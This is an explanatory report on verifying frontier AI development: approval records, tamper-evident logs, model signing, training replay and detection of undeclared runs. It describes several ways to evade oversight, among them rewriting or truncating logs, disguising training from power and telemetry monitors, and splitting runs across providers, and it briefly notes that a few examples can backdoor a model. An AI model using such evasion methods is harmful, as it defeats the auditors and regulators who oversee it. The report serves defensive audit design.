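At this level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause. On 18 August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold, though some of Astra's training and evaluation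 already met the new security requirements.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when it specified the Critical standard and who accepted that standard as sufficient. The 18 August post describes stronger requirements that the company had "defined and started implementing", and announces that OpenAI will revise the framework. It does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or name a decision-maker. An outsider can't tell from this post alone whether the company met the rule, waived it or changed its interpretation. A full approval record would distinguish these cases, since it would include an attestation if the company met the rule, a waiver if it waived the rule, or a policy amendment if it changed its interpretation.

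By 1 September OpenAI had gathered more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would receive the most advanced cybersecurity features. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of what the company called its most capable broadly deployed model.

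A staged release of this kind needs approval for each group of users as well as for the model. If testers and ordinary customers use the same weights, the filters and access lists would determine who can use the advanced features, and a hash of the weights wouldn't show this.

OpenAI (2026) also published a system card for Astra with a dated list of changes. On 29 September the company added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. The list shows when OpenAI disclosed dots, but it can't replace the approval record, which should show when someone authorised an always-on use of Astra and whether they relied on tests designed for shorter tasks.

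### The US government's part

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies a part in some release decisions. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) orders agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The framework was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

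Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The partners may get access well before a public launch. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

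News coverage also described the arrangement as voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported that Google and Microsoft had agreed the month before to give the government access to their models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, already had voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release.

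Some commentators argue that the government was licensing models in practice. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House staff member, claimed in June that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model. It added that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be available only to a few American companies at the government's request. The author, who says they do not speak for OpenAI, complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's proposal for federal legislation, asserts that the administration regularly blocks releases using unspecified criteria.

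The order's text can't settle this dispute, because officials can pressure a company without any legal power to license its products. But the commentators' assertions are weaker evidence than a written instruction or a company's own account would be. Hyperdimensional also predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard it found satisfactory. OpenAI broadly released Astra in September, so either officials were satisfied by then or their control was looser than the essay suggested.

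An approval record could make such disputes easier to resolve. It should name the agency and official, state whether they made a request or issued an order, cite any legal authority, and describe what the company changed as a result. Otherwise, a restriction an official requested looks like the company's own choice, and a company could blame the government for a delay it wanted anyway. Decisions that rely on the classified benchmark are harder to audit. The White House text lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate" and requires no public notice when a model becomes "covered". A company's auditor might therefore find a reference to evidence she has no clearance to read.

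*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares plans, published by OpenAI and Anthropic in June, that would give the government a formal role. OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could proceed if the evaluation missed its deadline. The submission date would then be a crucial entry in the record, because the deadline would be counted from it. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, so Alder's software would have to check for a government decision as well as the committee's signature.

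ARI would apply its rules to internal as well as public deployment. In an emergency, senior officials could halt the use of a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Alder's software would have to accept a withdrawal of approval from outside the company and record when the order was issued, when it lapses and any court extension.

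## How a log is protected against later alteration

An approval record is useful as evidence only if an auditor can tell whether somebody rewrote it after something went wrong. Whoever administers the machines that hold the log can usually edit it, so engineers focus on making changes detectable rather than impossible.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Ojewale and colleagues' library calculates an entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash. The library uses the standard function SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes, written as 64 characters. Suppose Alder's log for Tern has three entries. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.

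| | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 2 March: training started | GENESIS | 7b20 |
| Entry 2 | 28 May: evaluation of c7d2 completed, cyberattack score 38, limit 40 | 7b20 | e91c |
| Entry 3 | 3 June: deployment of c7d2 approved | e91c | 46fa |

After an accident, a manager changes the score from 38 to 18 so that the approval looks less risky. An auditor then replays the chain by recalculating every hash from the start and comparing it with the stored one. Entry 1 gives 7b20, which matches the stored hash. The altered entry 2 gives 0d53, but the stored hash is e91c, so the check fails there. If the manager has also replaced the stored hash with 0d53, entry 2 passes and the check fails at entry 3, which still lists e91c as the previous hash.

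*AuditableLLM* uses a chain of this kind for fine-tuning. After each training step, the software calculates

new hash = H(previous hash ‖ H(description of the step ‖ hash of the weight change ‖ time)),

where H is SHA-256 and ‖ means joining the items end to end. To test the chain, the researchers took a log of 1,000 entries and deleted an entry, changed the order of entries or corrupted a hash, with 20 trials of each. Their program found the first bad entry every time, in about 0.04 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the length of the log, so a million entries would take about 40 seconds. Compression reduced each entry to about 153 bytes, a quarter of its original size.

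These figures come from the same small fine-tuning setup as the 5.7% slowdown, with a single process writing the log, so they are weak evidence about a frontier run. The perfect detection rate is also unsurprising, because it follows from the design of the chain and the researchers did not recalculate the later hashes to hide the change in any of the three kinds of tampering.

### What the owner of the chain can still do

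The manager could do that by entering 0d53 as the previous hash in entry 3 and recalculating that entry's own hash, which changes from 46fa to, say, b812. Entry 3 is the last one in the log, so the auditor's replay now succeeds. Rewriting a longer log takes more computation but no more skill, and a program could probably rewrite a million entries in about the time it takes to verify them.

*AuditableLLM* notes that SHA-256 makes it infeasible to write a different history that ends in the same final hash. But the prototype keeps its log on the developer's own storage, and the paper assumes a developer that trains honestly but may later try to conceal what it did. Such a developer could alter the log and recalculate the whole chain, producing a new final hash. The paper's claim that any later change is detectable therefore holds only if someone outside the company has a copy of the original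 final hash.

Alder could also cut off the end of the log. If it deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this too requires the auditor to know the final hash or the number of entries from another source.

A chain also does not reveal a training run that nobody logged, because the entries before and after the gap link to each other normally. The remedies below protect only entries already in the log.

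### Signatures, timestamps, storage and witnesses

Alder can make rewriting the log harder by giving each writer a separate signing key, an option that Ojewale and colleagues mention for logs with several writers. The evaluation team signs entry 2 and the committee chair signs entry 3, and each signature covers both the entry's contents and the previous hash. The manager can still recalculate the hashes, but he can't produce the evaluation team's signature on a score of 18. He also can't reuse the chair's signature on entry 3, because it covers the old hash, e91c. He would need both keys or the help of both signers. Separate keys work poorly if one administrator can reach all of them, or if Alder's leadership can order everyone to sign again. They also don't reveal whether entries have been removed from the end of the log, because the remaining signatures are still valid.

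An outside timestamp makes it harder to rewrite a log and sign it again later. On 3 June Alder sends the log's final hash, 46fa, to a timestamping company, which adds the time and signs both. If everyone at Alder agrees in September to rewrite the log, its final hash will change to b812, and an honest timestamping company won't date the new hash to June. Sending the hash reveals nothing about the log's contents.

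However, Alder keeps the timestamps and chooses which ones to show. In June it could prepare two versions of the log, get timestamps for both, and later present whichever suited it. It could also cut the log back to an earlier entry that has a valid timestamp. If Alder had promised to get a timestamp every hour, an auditor would notice that the timestamps stopped too early, but she would not discover a second version with its own complete set.

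Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a date fixed in advance, so it preserves the original text, which hashes can't do. A failed hash check shows the auditor that somebody changed entry 2, but usually not what it contained before. A write-once copy would still have the score of 38. But if Alder owns the storage, Alder could copy a rewritten log onto a new system and present that to the auditor instead.

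Independent witnesses deal with these remaining problems by keeping evidence that Alder can't select or replace. Every hour, Alder sends the number of entries and the latest hash to several witnesses, such as a regulator, an accounting firm and a university. In June all three store "3 entries, 46fa". If Alder later shows the auditor only two entries, or a log whose latest hash is b812, it won't match the witnesses' records. If Alder sent different hashes to different witnesses, the auditor finds out when she compares them. The witnesses learn how fast the log is growing but nothing about its contents.

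An auditor can also act as a witness. After each successful check in *AuditableLLM*, she issues a certificate that includes the log's final hash at that time. If she keeps a copy, she can detect at her next visit whether Alder has rewritten any earlier entries. Alder can still change entries it wrote after the last hash it sent out, for up to an hour if it reports hashes hourly or up to a year if it relies on a yearly audit.

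Ojewale and colleagues also suggest that a neutral organisation could run a shared log for several companies. Alder would then have no copy of its own to rewrite, but the auditor would have to trust the neutral organisation instead.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

With a hash chain, a witness that has yesterday's and today's final hashes can't tell whether today's log extends yesterday's unless it processes every entry added in between. An auditor has a similar problem when checking a single old entry against the final hash. In a log of 1,048,576 entries that uses *AuditableLLM*'s formula, checking the oldest entry would require a 32-byte hash for every later one, or about 34 megabytes in total.

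A Merkle tree makes both checks much shorter. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies how to build one. The program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains, called the root. Before hashing, it puts one marker byte in front of entries and a different one in front of pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

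Suppose Alder adds a fourth entry on 4 June, when Tern goes live. Let a, b, c and d be the hashes of the training, evaluation, approval and launch entries. Leaving out the marker bytes, the roots before and after the launch are

root of three entries = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ c)

root of four entries = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. The auditor has the text of the evaluation entry, and a witness has given her the four-entry root. Alder sends her two hashes, a and H(c ‖ d). She hashes the evaluation entry to get b, combines it with a, combines the result with H(c ‖ d), and compares the final hash with the root. If the manager had changed the score, b would be different and the final hash would not match the root.

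Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Alder doesn't have to show the auditor any other entry. It should include a random number in each entry, though, because the proof may contain the hash of a neighbouring one. Without it, if the neighbouring entry could only be "approved" or "refused", the auditor could hash both possibilities and see which one matched.

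A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. The witness has stored the root of the three-entry log. After the launch, Alder sends it H(a ‖ b), c and d. The witness calculates the old root from H(a ‖ b) and c, and checks it against the stored one. It then adds d to calculate the new root, and checks that against the root Alder has just announced. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The witness can therefore run this check every hour without seeing the entries.

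### Certificate Transparency

The web has a working system of this kind, called Certificate Transparency. Companies called certification authorities issue the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. If an authority mistakenly or dishonestly issues a criminal a certificate for a bank's web address, the criminal can impersonate the bank.

Certificate Transparency helps a bank discover certificates issued for its website that it never requested, though it doesn't prevent authorities from issuing them. Authorities submit their certificates to transparency logs, which are public, append-only and built as Merkle trees. The bank, or a company working for it, searches the logs for certificates it didn't request. When a log operator accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Browsers can reject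 certificates that lack one. Laurie and colleagues note that a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice the fixed period before anyone could find it in the log, which would be two days if the period were 24 hours.

The log operator might cheat too. Suppose the criminal bribes it to show the victims' browsers a tree that contains the false certificate and the bank a tree that does not. Each tree has a correct root and valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither the bank nor the browsers can detect the deception on their own.

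Recipients can detect that the operator has shown them different logs by comparing their roots, because the operator signs every root it gives out. Two signed roots for the same number of entries should be identical, and if they differ, the operator's signatures prove that it cheated. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, the recipients can demand a consistency proof between them, which the operator can't produce because one tree contains a certificate that is missing from the other.

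This comparison is called gossip. In 2021, Laurie and colleagues described it as an active area of research, did not define a method for it, and concluded that users had to treat each log as a trusted third party. Browsers can reduce the risk by requiring signed timestamps from several logs, so that an attacker would have to corrupt several operators. Version 2.0 of the protocol has experimental status, though it builds on experience with using version 1.0.

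The system would be harder to reproduce for AI training. A bank has a strong reason to look for false certificates in its name, and browsers can refuse a certificate that no log has accepted. Alder's log would need someone equally motivated to examine it, perhaps a regulator or an insurer, and someone able to refuse an unlogged model, such as the cloud company that runs it. Publishing the entries would also reveal Alder's plans to competitors, a problem certificates don't have because they are meant to be public. If Alder published only hashes, outsiders could detect a rewritten entry but couldn't read the entries to spot suspicious ones.

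### Signed model files

Some AI companies already sign finished model files, and some of the signing tools use a transparency log. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, settings and tokenizer. The OMS program lists all the files with their hashes and signs the whole list, so verification fails if anyone changes one of them. The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

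A developer can sign a model with a company certificate, with a simple key, or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the last option. When training ends, the training program proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in its transparency log. The developer distributes the proof of inclusion with the model, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

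A rogue insider with the right login could sign a model in the company's name, and the public log entry would expose him only once a colleague noticed it. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents such releases is therefore true only if somebody is watching the log. For this reason, the documentation for the software release *model-signing 1.1.1* advises companies to monitor the log for signatures in their own name.

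NVIDIA has gone furthest in using the format. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users check the signature against a certificate downloaded from NVIDIA. The steps NVIDIA gives them don't include checking a public log, and would not reveal that a thief had signed a model with NVIDIA's key. A screenshot in the same post shows the "signed" badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature is evidence that NVIDIA published those files, and a user who wants evidence about the training would have to get it from Meta.

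Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tried a version that uses Sigstore's log. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This is convenient, but if someone replaced the weights between training and upload, Kaggle would sign the replacement. NVIDIA signs just before publication, which leaves a similar gap. A developer could close both gaps by signing the weights as soon as training ends.

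The signatures don't yet provide a training record. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still listed training data sources, model version and hardware as information to add in future. That November, OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced a plan to sign individual models first, then link the signatures to show which model came from which, and finally add rules that software can enforce. By July 2026, OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast episode with Maruseac, was presenting OMS as a way to track datasets and AI agent workflows as well as models.

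Anyone who relies on these signatures for many years also has to plan for changes in the log. *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version of Sigstore's transparency log and warned that the 2025 copy would eventually shut down after a 2026 copy replaced it. If Alder has to keep its records for ten years, it should store the proofs and signed roots itself, because the same log may not be available in 2036.

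Model signing is most useful to people who download a model. The bank that rents access to Tern never receives the weights, so it depends on Alder to verify the signature when loading the model and to report the result honestly.

### False entries

All these methods protect a false entry just as well as a true one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves this problem to the user, who decides whether to trust the signer and, if so, believes any claim with a valid signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the user then trusts that signer less. This approach is reasonable for someone choosing between models on a website, who can pick another one. But a regulator can't replace Alder with a more honest developer of Tern, and it has to discover the false claim before it can trust Alder any less.

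Suppose the evaluation team ran only two-thirds of its cyberattack tests on 28 May but wrote "evaluation completed". The team signs the entry, the timestamping company dates it correctly, and the three witnesses store matching roots. The team can't later deny what it wrote. But when the auditor replays the log in September, every check succeeds, and she can't tell from the log that a third of the tests never ran.

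## How outsiders can check that the records match the training

To find a false entry, an auditor has to compare the log with outside evidence. If Alder has declared Tern's pretraining, the auditor can repeat part of it and check the result against the log. If Alder trained a second model and never logged it, she has nothing to repeat and has to look for traces of the run in chip inventories, customer accounts or electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the problem into verifying the declared uses of computing power and establishing that there are no undeclared ones.

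### Replaying part of a run

Repeating all of Tern's pretraining would occupy 50,000 chips for another 54 days. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that routinely repeated whole training runs would spend as much on computing power as all the developers combined. In partial re-execution, the auditor repeats only selected segments, each running from one saved checkpoint to the next. She loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and compares the resulting weights with those in the second checkpoint.

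*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method partly so that a developer could prove it had trained a disputed model. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings and a list of the data used in each step. The verifier reruns the segments in which the weights changed most and accepts them if the results are close enough to the recorded ones. If training started from another model's weights, that model needs a proof too, so the proofs form a lineage much like Alder's parent hashes.

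*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea to regulation. In this design, AI chips hash the weights in their memory at random times and store the result. An inspector later reads these hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer must produce a training transcript (the data, settings and checkpoints) that accounts for each one.

Choi and colleagues then looked for a way to test such transcripts with little computation. For a while, a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. A verifier can therefore test neighbouring checkpoints on a small sample of the data and check whether the improvement appears at the point where the transcript records that data. Testing 1% of the data took 1.3% of the original training computation. The experiments covered models of up to 1 billion parameters. The tests miss small additions of data, and the protocol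 does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist in advance. Researchers found the early schemes open to forgery, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both their robustness and their use on very large runs as unsolved.

In recent systems, the developer has to commit to its records before anyone chooses which ones to check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer hashes each epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier then selects segments using a random number that did not exist when the root was published, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger. The developer keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest, so it stores at most one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments already selected.

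In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) use the same order of events to audit a company that fine-tunes a model for a client. To repeat a step exactly, the auditor restores the weights, the position in the dataset, the state of the random-number generator, and the running averages used to calculate each change to the weights. The researchers tested a prototype on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA. A random audit caught a false report of how far the weights had moved in one step. The prototype also caught skipped updates and false loss figures, but in those tests the researchers aimed the checks at the false steps, so the results don't show how often a random audit would find them.

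### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false, a random check misses them with probability 1 − f. For k checks,

probability of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 2% of segments are false, checking 150 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.98^150). This chance does not depend on the total number of segments, so 150 checks are enough for a run of any length. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses the same property to audit companies that sell access to models, where checking every answer would be infeasible.

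Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If one segment in a thousand is false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. Xia and colleagues calculate that 10 random checks on a run of 200 steps would find a single false step only 5% of the time. The formula assumes that a false segment always fails the check. If the auditor's comparison detects only half of the false segments she replays, her 150 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%. Alder must not be able to predict the sample, or it could train the chosen segments honestly and falsify the others.

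Shorter segments take less computation to check. Suppose Alder saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints during Tern's pretraining, one every 78 minutes. Replaying 150 segments would repeat 15% of the run and take 9.75 million chip-hours. With 100,000 checkpoints, one every 47 seconds, the same number of checks would take 97,500 chip-hours, or about four days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. But saving more checkpoints takes more storage. If the training program keeps two running averages for each weight, at four bytes each, a full checkpoint of Tern grows from 4 to 20 terabytes, and 100,000 of them fill 2 million terabytes. *SciCheck*'s deletion rule would reduce this, but a large pretraining run may go through its data only once, so Alder would have to let the auditor draw segments every day or so. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster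 and save checkpoints more often, so that the verifier replays only a short piece.

An auditor might also save work by focusing on suspicious steps. In Xia and colleagues' system, the company reports the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, and steps with unusual values get extra checks. In 200-step runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, this method flagged 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the guided audits took 49% and 67% less time than purely random ones in two cases with wrong learning rates, but 38% more in a case with skipped updates. The savings in practice are uncertain because the researchers chose the number of checks knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know.

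### Why an honest replay can fail to match

Chips round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the final answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, loses the second 4 in the same way, and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same hardware can produce different numbers when the low-level scheduling changes.

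These differences make the hashes useless for comparison, so the auditor has to compare the weights directly and decide how large a difference to accept. Jia and colleagues set a tolerance that depends on the hardware, the model and the training settings. *SciCheck* measures the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. A tolerance wide enough for honest developers also leaves room for small alterations. These could matter a great deal, because a few training examples can be enough to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

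In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the differences by using software that does every sum in a fixed order. Their company, Gensyn, wrote the software, and they used it to pretrain a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay a step on a single NVIDIA card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and should get exactly the published result. By Gensyn's own measurements, training this way took about five times as much chip time as optimised ordinary training. At that rate, Tern's pretraining would take 325 million chip-hours instead of 65 million, which no competing company is likely to accept. The overhead could also be different on a frontier cluster. With six machines, combining results between them in a fixed order took 3.5 times as long as the standard method, and Alder would have thousands of machines.

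If Alder lets the auditor use its hardware, she may not need all of this. Ordinary training software often has a deterministic mode, which Donaghy and colleagues say gives the same result each time on the same machine. Xia and colleagues used deterministic replay to reproduce 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains few weights, so the result is encouraging for auditing the bank's fine-tuned variant of Tern but is weaker evidence about auditing Tern's pretraining.

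An exact match shows that the recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the data were suitable. Xia and colleagues exclude cases where a company openly commits to harmful data and trains on it exactly as recorded.

### Hardware attestation

Replay gives the auditor access to weights and data that Alder would rather keep secret. One alternative is hardware attestation, which uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with this key. If Alder's chips all signed the hash of an approved training program, the auditor would have evidence that this program had run, without seeing the weights.

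*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines the idea with replay, for customers who fine-tune a proprietary model. The company trains on ordinary chips and sends the customer hashes of intermediate results. If the customer later asks for a check, the company repeats small parts of the work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs there. Each part is small enough to fit in the protected area, and the customer never has to see the model.

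Hardware attestation requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the chip's owner has physical access to it. Shavit writes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat the attestation, so he would also have inspectors look for signs of tampering.

In hardware attestation, each chip signs only for its own software, so model size is a poor measure of progress. The hard part is combining the statements of thousands of chips into reliable evidence about one run. Baker and colleagues report that some of the necessary security features are already common. But they say it is still an unsolved problem to use verified system software to establish which training code ran and where the model and data were. They present verification of this kind, for thousands of chips working for months, as something states could eventually build.

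### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs. The developer expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Alder could in principle prove that a particular program turned a dataset with a known hash into Tern's weights, while keeping the dataset and weights secret.

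Such a proof is quick to verify but slow to produce. Training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because the gradients, the running averages and the random choice of data all add equations (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, 2025). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about 10 million parameters. Tern has 200,000 times as many parameters, but even at that speed, if its pretraining took a million steps, proving them one after another would take more than 28 years.

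For language models, researchers have made more progress with fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a proof of the entire LoRA fine-tuning process, including every weight update, for models with billions of parameters.

Liang and colleagues scaled to 13 billion parameters by proving a model's test scores instead of its training. In their protocol, the developer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score those weights achieve on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proofs for the main operations took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to verify. An auditor could use this protocol to check a reported test score for Tern without seeing its weights. It would work for tests with a simple numerical score on fixed texts, but much less well for a cyberattack evaluation in which the model uses tools for hours.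 It would not show which data Alder used.

### Looking for undeclared runs

If Alder rents its chips, the cloud company has records that Alder doesn't control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what such companies already collect for commercial reasons, including the number and type of chips, the hours of use, the connections between chips, and the power and network traffic. If the bill shows 50,000 connected chips in use for 54 days and Alder's log shows no large run, Alder would need to explain the mismatch. But the bill alone would look much the same if Alder had used the chips to answer customers' questions.

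The cloud company can try to recognise training from chip and network activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites programs that did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Programs this accurate would still raise many false alarms if undeclared training is rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training, and the program misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 of the undeclared training jobs and 495 of the other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false.

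*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that customers may also disguise training as other work, or divide a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Detecting a divided run depends on every company recognising the training on its own machines, so a good disguise can hide a divided run too.

A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to keep records on it, so outsiders need to know how many chips it has. Shavit would track advanced chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies make them. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips and read the stored hashes. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, slightly larger than Tern's, he calculates that inspecting 60 chips a year out of 100,000 would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. If there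 were 10 million chips, they would need to inspect about 6,000 a year. Smaller runs leave evidence on fewer chips, so for a run the size of GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, they would need to inspect 24,300 a year out of 100,000.

These figures depend on chips storing the hashes reliably. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. He also had no dependable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

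A chip inventory is still useful without the stored hashes. Suppose Alder owns 80,000 chips, which gives it 104 million chip-hours during the 1,300 hours of Tern's pretraining. Tern used 65 million, and Alder attributes another 30 million to customers and small experiments. At Tern's average speed, the remaining 9 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The chips may instead have been idle or under repair during those hours, and an electricity meter can help show whether they were computing.

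A power meter may also reveal whether a data centre is training a model. In most large training runs, the chips work in sync, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with each training step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a program that looks for this pattern in readings taken at least twice a second. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in data centres that claimed to be only running finished models, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight ways they tried to hide a run evaded the program. In its strongest form, this method hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the method also raised the computation needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

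In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training by power use. Kimpson and colleagues' October figures fill that gap, but they come from simulations and compare training with running finished models. A real data centre might also be doing climate simulations or financial modelling, which power readings alone can't reliably distinguish from AI training. Reinforcement learning could also be hard to detect. In Tern's later stage, 64% of the computation went into generating attempts, which resembles ordinary use of a model, so the rhythm of training would probably be fainter in the power readings.

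Network measurements give more direct evidence of the work being done. Baker and colleagues describe taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. Some versions could be added to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips. Verifying from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job is still an open problem.

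### Layers of verification between states

States that agree to limit AI development would face both problems at once, and a government can hide things that a company can't. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people, and are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The study is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute. It draws on 18 interviews with experts and had not yet gone through formal peer review.

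Several layers of checks are valuable because each can catch violations that another misses. If three layers each independently miss 30% of violations, only 2.7% escape all three. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, but some failures would be shared. For example, a meter or a tap can't measure chips in a building inspectors don't know about, so a hidden data centre could escape both. To find such sites, Baker and colleagues propose relying on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, with satellite images as a supplement.

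The layers that depend on people also need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews have precedents in other fields. How well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is similarly doubtful about the available technology, but argues that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for what is missing. Much of the difficulty would then be political rather than technical, since a state would have to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings.

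All these plans are for large runs. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. The short fine-tuning run that changed Tern's weights from c7d2 to e04f would be far below that limit, although Shavit notes that fine-tuning an existing large model can do substantial harm.

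## How a central registry of frontier models would work

An inspector comparing Alder's chips with its declared training runs needs the declarations in one place. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that governments knew only what developers chose to disclose. They proposed that each country require developers to register any model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A developer would file a confidential description of the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. A secure office, perhaps within the Department of Commerce in the US, would keep the descriptions but not receive the weights or training data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

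A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-authored, developed this short commentary into a detailed design. The proposed registry would collect only the information a government needs to follow the technology, enforce its rules and write better ones.

### Which models enter

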